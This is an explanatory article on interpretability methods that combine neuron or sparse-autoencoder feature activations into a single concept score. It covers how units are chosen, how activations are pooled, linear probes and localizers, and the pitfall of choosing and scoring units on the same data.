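# Combining neurons or features into a single score for a concept in neural networks

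## What is a concept score computed from a group of units?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, often want to know whether those numbers reflect a particular concept, such as French text or a bug in a program. A common method is to pick a group of internal units that seem to belong to the concept, combine their values into one number, called a group score, and treat that score as the strength of the concept.

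Researchers mostly leave the word "concept" loosely defined. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. A dog and the colour red both qualify. Something people have no name for might also qualify, although in practice a group score starts from a concept that somebody can describe and label.

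### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, its value after layer $i$ is

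$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output.

An activation is the value that any of these internal quantities takes on a given input. A neuron is one coordinate inside the MLP. In the simplest version, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This function acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out the neurons as axes. It does not single out the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate those axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get essentially the same model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes concepts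 more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

### Why one neuron is a poor detector

One neuron, rather than a group, would be enough to detect the concept of blue if it were active on every mention of blue and on nothing else. Such neurons exist, but Elhage and colleagues judged them rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so a high activation doesn't show which concept is present. A concept also usually activates several neurons, none of which covers all its cases, so a low activation in one neuron doesn't show that the concept is absent.

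The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five properties in two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions in a pentagon overlap, so when one property is present, others appear faintly present too. This interference does little harm if the properties rarely occur together, and a ReLU can cut off the small false readings. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does.

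Superposition in real language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two properties each start with their own neuron, and the pair of directions is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both properties, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), many neurons that are active for both senses of "bank" just encode the word form, but standard measures still count them as superposition.

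Some neurons are more selective than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that in larger models, the "Rosetta neurons" concentrate their effect on the output more sharply on a few vocabulary items, while the remaining neurons stay near the minimum on the same measure. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, they found that a group of about 200 MLP neurons, rather than a single neuron, nearly accounts for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, though the group is a tiny fraction of the model.

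### Sparse autoencoders

The other response is to replace neurons with better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The encoder computes the activation of each feature $i$ from the vector $x$:

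$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right).$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}.$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $F$ is the number of features. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\rVert$, which pushes most features to zero on any one token. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, of which an average of fewer than 300 were active per token.

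These features differ from individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, and on average the features were easier to describe in words than neurons. But the rebuilt vector is an approximation. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the dictionary, where no score built on features can detect it. Using features instead of neurons also does not remove the need for a group, because one concept may be split among several features, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a narrower one covers.

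### The four steps

Let $G$ be the chosen group of units and $a_{i,t}(x)$ the activation of unit $i$ at token $t$ of text $x$. A typical group score has the form

$$S(x) = \operatorname{pool}_t \left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i\big(a_{i,t}(x)\big)\right], \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \theta.$$

The user has to choose the group $G$ and a transformation $\phi_i$ that puts the units on a common scale. The user then pools the activations (reduces many to one) over units, here by a mean, and over tokens, and sets a threshold $\theta$. Some users skip the threshold and use the raw score.

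An invented example shows how much the score depends on these choices. The concept is cooking, and the group is three SAE features labeled "recipe steps", "kitchen equipment" and "temperatures". The transformation divides each feature's activation by its maximum on a reference set of texts, which is 8, 4 and 4 respectively. The text is "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees", and for simplicity the example uses only three of its tokens.

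| Feature | "Preheat" | "oven" | "degrees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe steps | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Kitchen equipment | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Temperatures | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Mean over features | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Pooling over tokens by the maximum gives the recipe sentence a score of 0.33, and pooling by the mean gives 0.25. The sentence "The nurse recorded forty degrees" also has three tokens that count. If the temperature feature reaches its full value of 4 on "degrees" and everything else stays at zero, the mean over features on that token is 0.33. Under the maximum rule, the two sentences then have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Under the mean rule, the nurse sentence scores 0.11, and a threshold of 0.2 separates them. In a long document with only one line of recipe, though, the mean would fall towards zero but the maximum would not.

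### Measuring a score, and the linear probe

To find out whether a score works, one needs texts with labels, some containing the concept and some not. The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(S(x^+) > S(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(S(x^+) = S(x^-)\big).$$

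Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three cooking texts score 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, and three others score 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02, the cooking text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

The standard rival to a group score is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

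$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The kinship is close. For a single token, a group score that averages rescaled activations is a probe with hand-set weights: each unit in the group gets a fixed positive weight and every other unit gets zero. It saves the training and is easier to read, and it gives up whatever better weights would have added.

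A successful probe shows that the information can be read out, but a probe can also fail when the information is there. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent properties, each present with probability $p$, are stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ goes wrong only when both properties are present, so it is almost perfect when they are rare. The best linear reading, however, explains only half of each property's variance, no matter how rare the properties are.

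### An early measurement in image networks

The comparison between one unit and many is older than work on language models. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) made it for image classifiers, chiefly AlexNet. Their units are filters, which detect patterns and produce an activation at every location of an image. The test set, BRODEN, had over 60,000 images with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The study used 1,189 concepts, 682 of which came with outlines showing where the concept appeared in the image.

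The first task, segmentation, was to mark the area that the concept covers. A single filter marked every location where its activation was in its own top 0.5%, and the filter that did best on the training images was used for each concept. The combined score used the same on-or-off signals from all filters in a layer, with one learned weight per filter. The second task, classification, was to tell whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Its score was a weighted sum of each filter's average activation over the image. Both group scores used learned weights, whereas a simpler score would weight every filter equally.

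In classification, combinations of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 85% to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer. In segmentation, the share fell from 91.6% in the first layer to 75.7% in the fifth, though for some colours the combination did up to four times as well as the single filter. Fong and Vedaldi attribute many of the combinations' worse results to scarce data. Of the 133 concepts that the combination classified worse than the single filter in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, too few to fit so many weights. Classification performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, and by about 15 for scenes. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

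They also counted how often the same filter was the best one for different concepts. About 15% of the first layer's filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing was unavoidable, because there were 10.7 concepts per filter in segmentation and 18.6 in classification, and every concept has a best filter even if that filter is poor. The uneven distribution is more informative, since in most layers a substantial portion of filters was never the best for any concept. Some sharing also made sense, as with one fifth-layer filter that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

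### Three claims that a score may support

*Net2Vec* established that combinations of filters detect concepts better than single filters do, but it did not test whether the network relies on those filters. People who report group scores often conflate three claims: that the score detects the concept, that the model uses these units to produce its output, and that the network holds the concept in these particular units. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, from statistical presence alone to a full account of the mechanism, but these three claims are enough for most disputes about group scores.

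Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and also on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. This is evidence that the feature detects code errors, but it is one-sided, because they found it much harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present. To test whether the model uses the feature, they set it to three times its maximum activation on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. They made no claim about the concept's location, because they suspected that many other features represent other kinds of code error.

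Changing a group of neurons can also affect what a probe detects more than it affects the model's own answer. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) gave language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, and ranked neurons by how well their activations picked out each trait. It then forced the top 30% of neurons for a chosen trait to high values. A linear probe on the model's activations switched to that trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits. The trait that the model named moved much less, by up to roughly 50%, and sometimes moved to an untargeted trait. The exact figures deserve little weight because the set of statements was small and the group of neurons very large, but the gap is a reason for caution about treating a probe's answer as the model's own.

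The claim about location needs the most evidence, because it is partly a claim about all the units outside the group. Successful steering is not enough to establish it. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but the model may still represent refusal in other places that nobody has looked at. A proper test has to check both the group and the units outside it. Arora and colleagues first fixed everything outside their group at its average value to see whether the behaviour remained, then fixed the group itself to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Their 200 or so neurons came close to passing both tests. However, the task was choosing between two forms of a verb in template sentences, which always have a clear right answer, and it is hard to see how to set up the same test for a concept as diffuse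 as deception.

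## How are the units in the group chosen?

There is no standard way to choose the units in a group. Most rules rank units by how closely they follow the concept and keep the top ones. In the formulas below, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on text $x$ after pooling over tokens. The average of $a_i(x)$ is $\mu_i^+$ over the positive texts, which contain the concept, and $\mu_i^-$ over the negative texts, which do not.

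### Searching automatic labels

The cheapest rule needs no positive or negative texts. Developers of an SAE often have a language model look at the passages on which each feature is most active and write a short label for it. A researcher can then search the labels for a word $w$:

$$G = \{\, i : \text{the label of feature } i \text{ contains } w \,\}.$$

Searching feature labels for "cooking" finds a feature labelled "cooking instructions" but misses one labelled "recipe steps". Searching by meaning instead of exact words could find both, but the group would still depend on labels that may be wrong. Labels are also based on a feature's strongest activations, so they give little idea of what its weaker activations respond to. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a study of image generators, separates describing a given feature from finding features for a given concept. Searching labels uses descriptions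 written for the first task to do the second, and the concept may have no feature whose label names it.

### Comparing positive and negative texts

With labelled texts, the simplest rule is the difference in mean activation:

$$d_i = \mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-.$$

This rule tends to pick units whose activations are large in general. A unit that averages 50 on positive texts and 47 on negative texts has a difference of 3, which puts it above a unit that goes from 0 to 2. Dividing by an estimate of the sampling error removes the effect of scale and gives Welch's t-statistic,

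$$t_i = \frac{\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-}{\sqrt{(s_i^+)^2/n^+ + (s_i^-)^2/n^-}},$$

where $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation in the two sets and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of texts.

Another way to remove scale is to look only at the order in which a unit ranks the texts. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, sorted sentences by a unit's activation, highest first, and computed the average precision of the ranking:

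$$\mathrm{AP}_i = \frac{1}{n^+} \sum_{k\,:\,k\text{th text is positive}} \frac{\text{positive texts among the first } k}{k}.$$

Average precision is 1 if every positive text ranks above every negative one. One study took a unit's highest activation in a sentence as its response and tested units on 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and as many negative ones. It tested 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, and 221,184 in RoBERTa Large. In RoBERTa Large, the median concept in the study's main category had seven units with an average precision of at least 0.95.

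Harada and Hamada used the same rule to find neurons for personality traits, with the statements about the other four traits as negatives. This changes what a given average precision means, because a unit that ranks texts at random scores about the share of positive texts, which is 0.5 when the sets are equal in size and 0.2 when one trait in five is positive. Harada and Hamada also found that the groups for different traits overlapped far less than expected by chance. The rule itself produces some of this separation, because a unit that ranks the statements for one trait at the top must rank those for the other traits lower.

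An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A researcher wants to choose two of four units, using their responses to three positive and three negative texts.

| Unit | Positive texts | Negative texts | Difference in means | Average precision | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 6, 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
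| C | 9, 8, 4 | 7, 3, 2 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 3.7 |

For unit A, the positive texts rank first, second and sixth, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6)/3, or 0.83. The difference in means picks A and C, while average precision and Welch's t both pick B and D. If the group score is the plain average of the two activations, A and C give an AUROC of 0.72 on these texts, and B and D give 1. But average precision ignores the size of activations, so it can pick units whose activations are too small to have much effect later in the network.

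### Entropy and share of activation

Some concepts come in sets. A neuron for French should be active on French and inactive on every other language, so a single pair of positive and negative sets is an awkward fit. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured $p_i^k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $i$ has an activation above zero. They then rescaled these rates to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread over the languages:

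$$q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_m p_i^m}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \log q_i^k.$$

With seven languages, a neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active in only one language, to log 7, or 1.95, if it is equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Entropy does not depend on how often a neuron is active overall, so a neuron that is active only on a handful of French tokens also has an entropy of 0. The selection rule excludes such neurons by requiring an activation rate above a threshold in at least one language. For Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 0.515, so every selected neuron was active on more than half of the tokens in some language. This favours neurons that respond to a language as a whole over neurons that respond to particular words. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which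 applies the rule to programming languages, warns that the result depends heavily on the thresholds.

A neuron with low entropy can also be active in more than one language. If it is equally active in two languages and silent in the other five, its entropy is log 2, or 0.69, which may be low enough for it to be selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such shared neurons still count as specific to each of their languages, and Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped. In LLaMA-2 70B, the rule selected only 836 neurons for English, against roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's dominant language needing fewer dedicated neurons. The gap could also arise if the model uses its English neurons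 to process other languages, because those neurons would then have high entropy and would not be selected.

For SAE features in image generators, Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, compared shares of activation. They wanted to stop the generator Stable Diffusion from producing chosen objects and styles, so they looked for features that take up more of the total activation on images of the concept than on other images:

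$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+ + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^- + \delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that accounts for 4% of all activation on cartoons and 1% on other images has a score of 0.03. Most features scored close to zero, and Cywiński and Deja kept only the features with scores above a percentile they tuned for each concept.

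If the total activation is the same in both sets, this rule ranks features exactly as the difference in means does, so features with large activations still have the advantage. The two rules give different results when the positive inputs activate all features more. For example, if every feature is 50% more active on the positive inputs, every difference in means is positive, but each feature's share of the total is unchanged, so this rule gives every feature a score of about zero.

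### Sparse probes and clusters of neurons

The rules so far judge each unit on its own. A sparse probe judges them together. It is a linear probe on all the units, trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty):

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{x} \mathrm{loss}\big(y_x,\ \sigma(w \cdot a(x) + b)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Here $y_x$ is the label of text $x$. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the units with non-zero weights form the group. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller group.

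This rule tends to pick units that complement each other. A near-copy of a unit already in the group adds almost nothing, so the rule may leave it out even if it is very selective. A slightly different sample of texts could change which of the two is picked. The group can also contain a unit that does not respond to the concept at all. For example, if one neuron responds to cooking and chemistry and another only to chemistry, a probe for cooking can subtract the second from the first. Averaging the group with equal weights would add the chemistry neuron instead, which makes the score worse. Baker describes a related method from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, which trains a series of probes, each using only the top neurons from the one before.

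One method does not need a named concept to start with. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, grouped neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, by the pieces of images that activate them. They start from a target neuron $a$, for example the output for the class "bee", cut images of that class into patches of various sizes, and take the 50 patches that activate the target most. Call this set $V_a$. They then look for a small set of neurons $S$ in the layer below whose removal would change those top patches as much as possible:

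$$S_a = \arg\min_{|S| \le \tau} \left| V_a^{\text{without } S} \cap V_a \right|.$$

Trying every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so they estimate each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients. This method adds up how sensitive the target is to a neuron as that neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions, usually 16.

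For each of these neurons, Cao and colleagues then sort the top patches into clusters of similar patches. They combine similar clusters from different neurons into larger clusters, and neurons with patches in the same larger cluster form a group. A polysemantic neuron can therefore be in several groups. In a late layer of ResNet50, the neurons for "bee" formed groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. To score a new image for a group, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean, so the score is close to zero if even one neuron's activation is near zero.

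In every layer tested, removing the selected neurons changed the top patches more on average than removing random sets of the same size. The comparison used 50 target neurons, with 100 random sets for each. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, and the estimated contributions predicted the effect of removal less well as the sets grew larger. The method also finds only groups that matter for its target neuron, so it may miss a concept that the network represents but does not use for that class.

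### The localizer procedure from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a localizer to find the parts of a person's brain that process language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) describes a common version. Participants read sentences and lists of non-words in a scanner, which measures responses in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers then select the 10% of voxels whose responses to the sentences and the non-words differ most.

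In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the output of every transformer block, and ranked the units by Welch's t. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units, so its top 1% is about 1,310 units. Setting the top 1% to zero badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models they tested, while zeroing random sets of the same size did little harm. One might have expected a weaker result, because these units are coordinates of the residual stream, and the architecture does not favor those axes over any others.

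*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a narrower contrast, between grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, and takes the absolute value of each activation before the t-test. A unit that becomes strongly negative on grammatical sentences can therefore enter the group, but in a plain average it would cancel out a unit that becomes strongly positive.

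The localizer has worked less well for more abstract abilities. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, researchers contrast ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this on 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Removing the top 1% of units did not reduce theory-of-mind performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing units selected with arithmetic problems reduced performance more than removing units selected with the stories.

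### When the two sets differ in more than the concept

Rules that use positive and negative examples pick up any consistent difference between them. If the positive texts are news reports about fraud and the negative texts are recipes, a unit that responds to company names, sums of money or a journalist's style would look like a fraud unit.

Suau and colleagues used two sets of concepts. In the first set, of 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences contained a word in one particular sense, such as "note" in music, and the negative sentences did not contain the word. In the second, of 297, the negative sentences contained the same word in a different sense, so a unit that detected only the word could not tell them from the positive ones. In RoBERTa Large, 197 concepts in the first set had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997, but only 15 in the second had one that reached 0.985.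 Much of the apparent selectivity for meaning in the first set may therefore be selectivity for a word.

The positive and negative texts also often differ in length. Suau and colleagues took each unit's maximum over tokens so that sentences of any length would give one comparable number, but a longer text has more chances to reach a high maximum. A unit that is highly active on a random 1% of tokens will be highly active at least once in 18% of texts with 20 tokens and in 63% of texts with 100 tokens. When the positive texts are longer, such a unit looks selective for the concept even though its activity is random.

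Units chosen for a language may respond to its script more than to its grammar or vocabulary. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy rule to both neurons and SAE features and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 70B answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The model could still write some Chinese, so at least some of those neurons seem to have responded to the characters more than to the language. Topic may also affect which neurons are chosen, because the texts were Wikipedia articles, and editions in different languages do not cover the same subjects to the same extent.

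The prompt can cause a similar problem. Harada and Hamada gave the model each personality statement, asked it to name the trait, and measured activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The neurons they chose may respond partly to the word the model is about to produce.

The usual remedy is to make the two sets as similar as possible apart from the concept. For images, Baker marks the outline of the object and trains probes to separate positive from negative patches taken from the same pictures, so the patches share the prompt, style and background. The closest equivalent for text is a pair of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. Such pairs are much harder to write for fraud or deception, because changing whether a passage is deceptive usually changes what it is about.

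Another option is to test the chosen units on other kinds of text. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in vocabulary and grammar, so AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried scrambled lists of real words and grammatical sentences made of invented words. The brain's language areas respond most to normal sentences, less to these two, and least to scrambled non-words. The model units showed a similar pattern, which suggests that they respond to both vocabulary and grammar.

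### Choosing and scoring on the same data

The other general fault arises even when the two sets are perfectly matched. With enough units to choose from, some will follow the labels by luck. Take the ten positive and ten negative stories of the theory-of-mind localizer and a model with 131,072 units, and suppose that all the activations are independent random numbers. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty stories rank highest, and only one of them puts all ten positive stories on top. The expected number of units that separate the stories perfectly is therefore

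$$\frac{131{,}072}{184{,}756} \approx 0.71,$$

and the chance of finding at least one is $1 - e^{-0.71}$, or about 51%. The AUROC of a random unit has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^+ + n^- + 1}{12\, n^+ n^-}} = \sqrt{\frac{21}{1200}} \approx 0.13,$$

so the top 1% of these useless units would all have an AUROC of about 0.8 or more.

Using more texts reduces chance separation for single units, but not for the group score. With 240 texts in each set, the standard deviation of a random unit's AUROC falls to 0.026, and the best of the 131,072 random units would reach an AUROC of only about 0.62. But each of the 1,310 units in the top 1% is slightly more active on the positive texts, by about 0.24 standard deviations on average. Averaging the units preserves this difference while the rest of the noise cancels out. The noise in the average is only $1/\sqrt{1310}$, or about 0.03 standard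 deviations, so the group score would separate all 480 texts almost perfectly even though no unit in it carries any information. Real units are correlated, so less of the noise cancels, but the group score would still overstate the separation.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this fault in neuroscience in 2009 and called it circular analysis. The remedy is to choose the units on one set of texts and measure the score on another, where random units have an average AUROC of 0.5. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this when they measured how their units respond to different kinds of text, using sentences and non-words that they had not used to select the units. Harada and Hamada do not describe checking their ranking on anything other than their 60 statements, and a random unit would need to score only about half a standard deviation above average to reach their top 30%. A rule that keeps a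 fixed percentage of units always selects some, even if none of them follows the concept, whereas a fixed cut-off, such as an average precision of 0.95, can select none. Chance selection may also have contributed to the poor results for theory of mind, and Jamaa and colleagues call for larger and more varied sets of stories.

Researchers who also use data to choose the size of the group need another set for the final test. Baker holds out 20% of the images of a concept and keeps the smallest number of features whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. He splits the data by image so that patches from one image are never in both sets. But he ranks the features using all the images, so the held-out images are not a fully independent check of the group. He runs the final test on images the model generates from different prompts.

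Testing on new data does not remove a difference between the positive and negative sets if the new sets differ in the same way. For example, a unit that detects the word "note" will keep its high score on any number of new sentences, as long as the word appears only in the positive ones.

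## How are many activations turned into one number?

A group of units produces many activations for each text, one for every unit at every token. One pooling rule combines the activations across units, and another combines them across tokens. Either rule can change which texts score highest, so a poor choice can spoil the score even when the units are well chosen.

### Pooling over units

We compare six common rules using an invented group of three units. On a reference set of ordinary texts, unit A has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while units B and C each have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Text 1 gives activations of 6, 0 and 0, and text 2 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.8. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of units, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on the reference set.

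| Rule | Formula | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i a_i$ | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$ | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Standardised mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Weighted sum (weights 1, 5, 5) | $\sum_i w_i a_i$ | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_i a_i$ | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Count of active units | number of units with $a_i > 0$ | 1 | 3 |

For a fixed group of units, the sum and the mean always rank texts in the same order. Using either one assumes that a point of activation is equally strong evidence whichever unit it comes from. That assumption fails for unit A because its activation varies 15 times as much as that of B or C, so A determines the result almost alone.

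The standardised mean averages how many standard deviations each unit's activation is from that unit's mean. In text 1, unit A is (6 − 1)/3, or 1.67, standard deviations above its mean, and B and C are each 0.5 below theirs, so the average is 0.22. In text 2, A is at its mean, and B and C are 4 and 3.5 standard deviations above theirs, so the average is 2.5. This reverses the order of the two texts, which is an improvement only if B and C follow the concept. Standardising puts the units on a common scale, but it assumes that they are equally informative, and it amplifies any unit that varies little and carries only noise.

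It also gives great influence to units that are rarely active, which most SAE features are. Suppose a feature has the same activation on a share $p$ of the reference texts and is zero on the rest. Whenever it is active, its standardised value is

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

whatever the size of the activation. A feature that is active on one text in ten gets a value of 3, and a feature that is active on one in a thousand gets 31.6. A single rare feature can therefore outweigh ten common ones. Dividing by the maximum on the reference set, as in the cooking example, avoids this problem, but then one extreme text sets the scale for each unit.

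A weighted sum lets the user give some units more say than others. The best weights depend partly on how the units are correlated.

The maximum suits a concept that is divided among several narrow units, since any one of them can produce a high score. This also means that a single wrongly active unit can produce a false high score. If each of 50 units is wrongly active on 1% of negative texts, and the errors are independent, at least one unit is wrongly active on 39% of those texts. As unit A shows, the maximum needs the units to share a common scale as much as the mean does.

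A count ignores how active each unit is, so no unit can dominate the score, but a barely active unit counts as much as a very active one. Classifiers can still perform well without activation sizes. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on features recorded only as on or off beat probes on the model's own activations. A count works poorly for neurons that are above zero on half of all tokens, unless the user sets a higher cut-off for each neuron.

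### When a group score is a direction

Put the activations of all neurons in a layer into one vector $a$, and put the weights into another vector $w$, with zeros for neurons outside the group. A weighted sum is then a dot product:

$$\sum_i w_i a_i = w \cdot a = \lVert w \rVert \times (\text{length of } a \text{ along the direction of } w).$$

A weighted sum over a group of neurons is a projection onto a direction whose coordinates are zero for every neuron outside the group. The plain mean gives every neuron in the group the same weight. The standardised mean gives neuron $i$ a weight of $1/(n\sigma_i)$ and adds the same constant to every text's score.

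At the other extreme, every coordinate has a weight. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built scores of this kind for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then recorded the residual stream while the model read the stories, and averaged it over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let $u_e$ be the average for emotion $e$. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions removes what the stories have in common:

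$$v_e = u_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} u_{e'}.$$

This is close to the difference in means that other researchers use to rank units, but here each coordinate's difference becomes its weight, and the score includes every coordinate.

The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions along which its activations varied there, enough to explain 50% of the variance. They removed those directions from each emotion vector:

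$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k,$$

where the $p_k$ are the neutral directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The score of an activation vector $x$ is $v_e \cdot x$, so the correction changes the weights but leaves the score a weighted sum. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies a similar recipe to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones.

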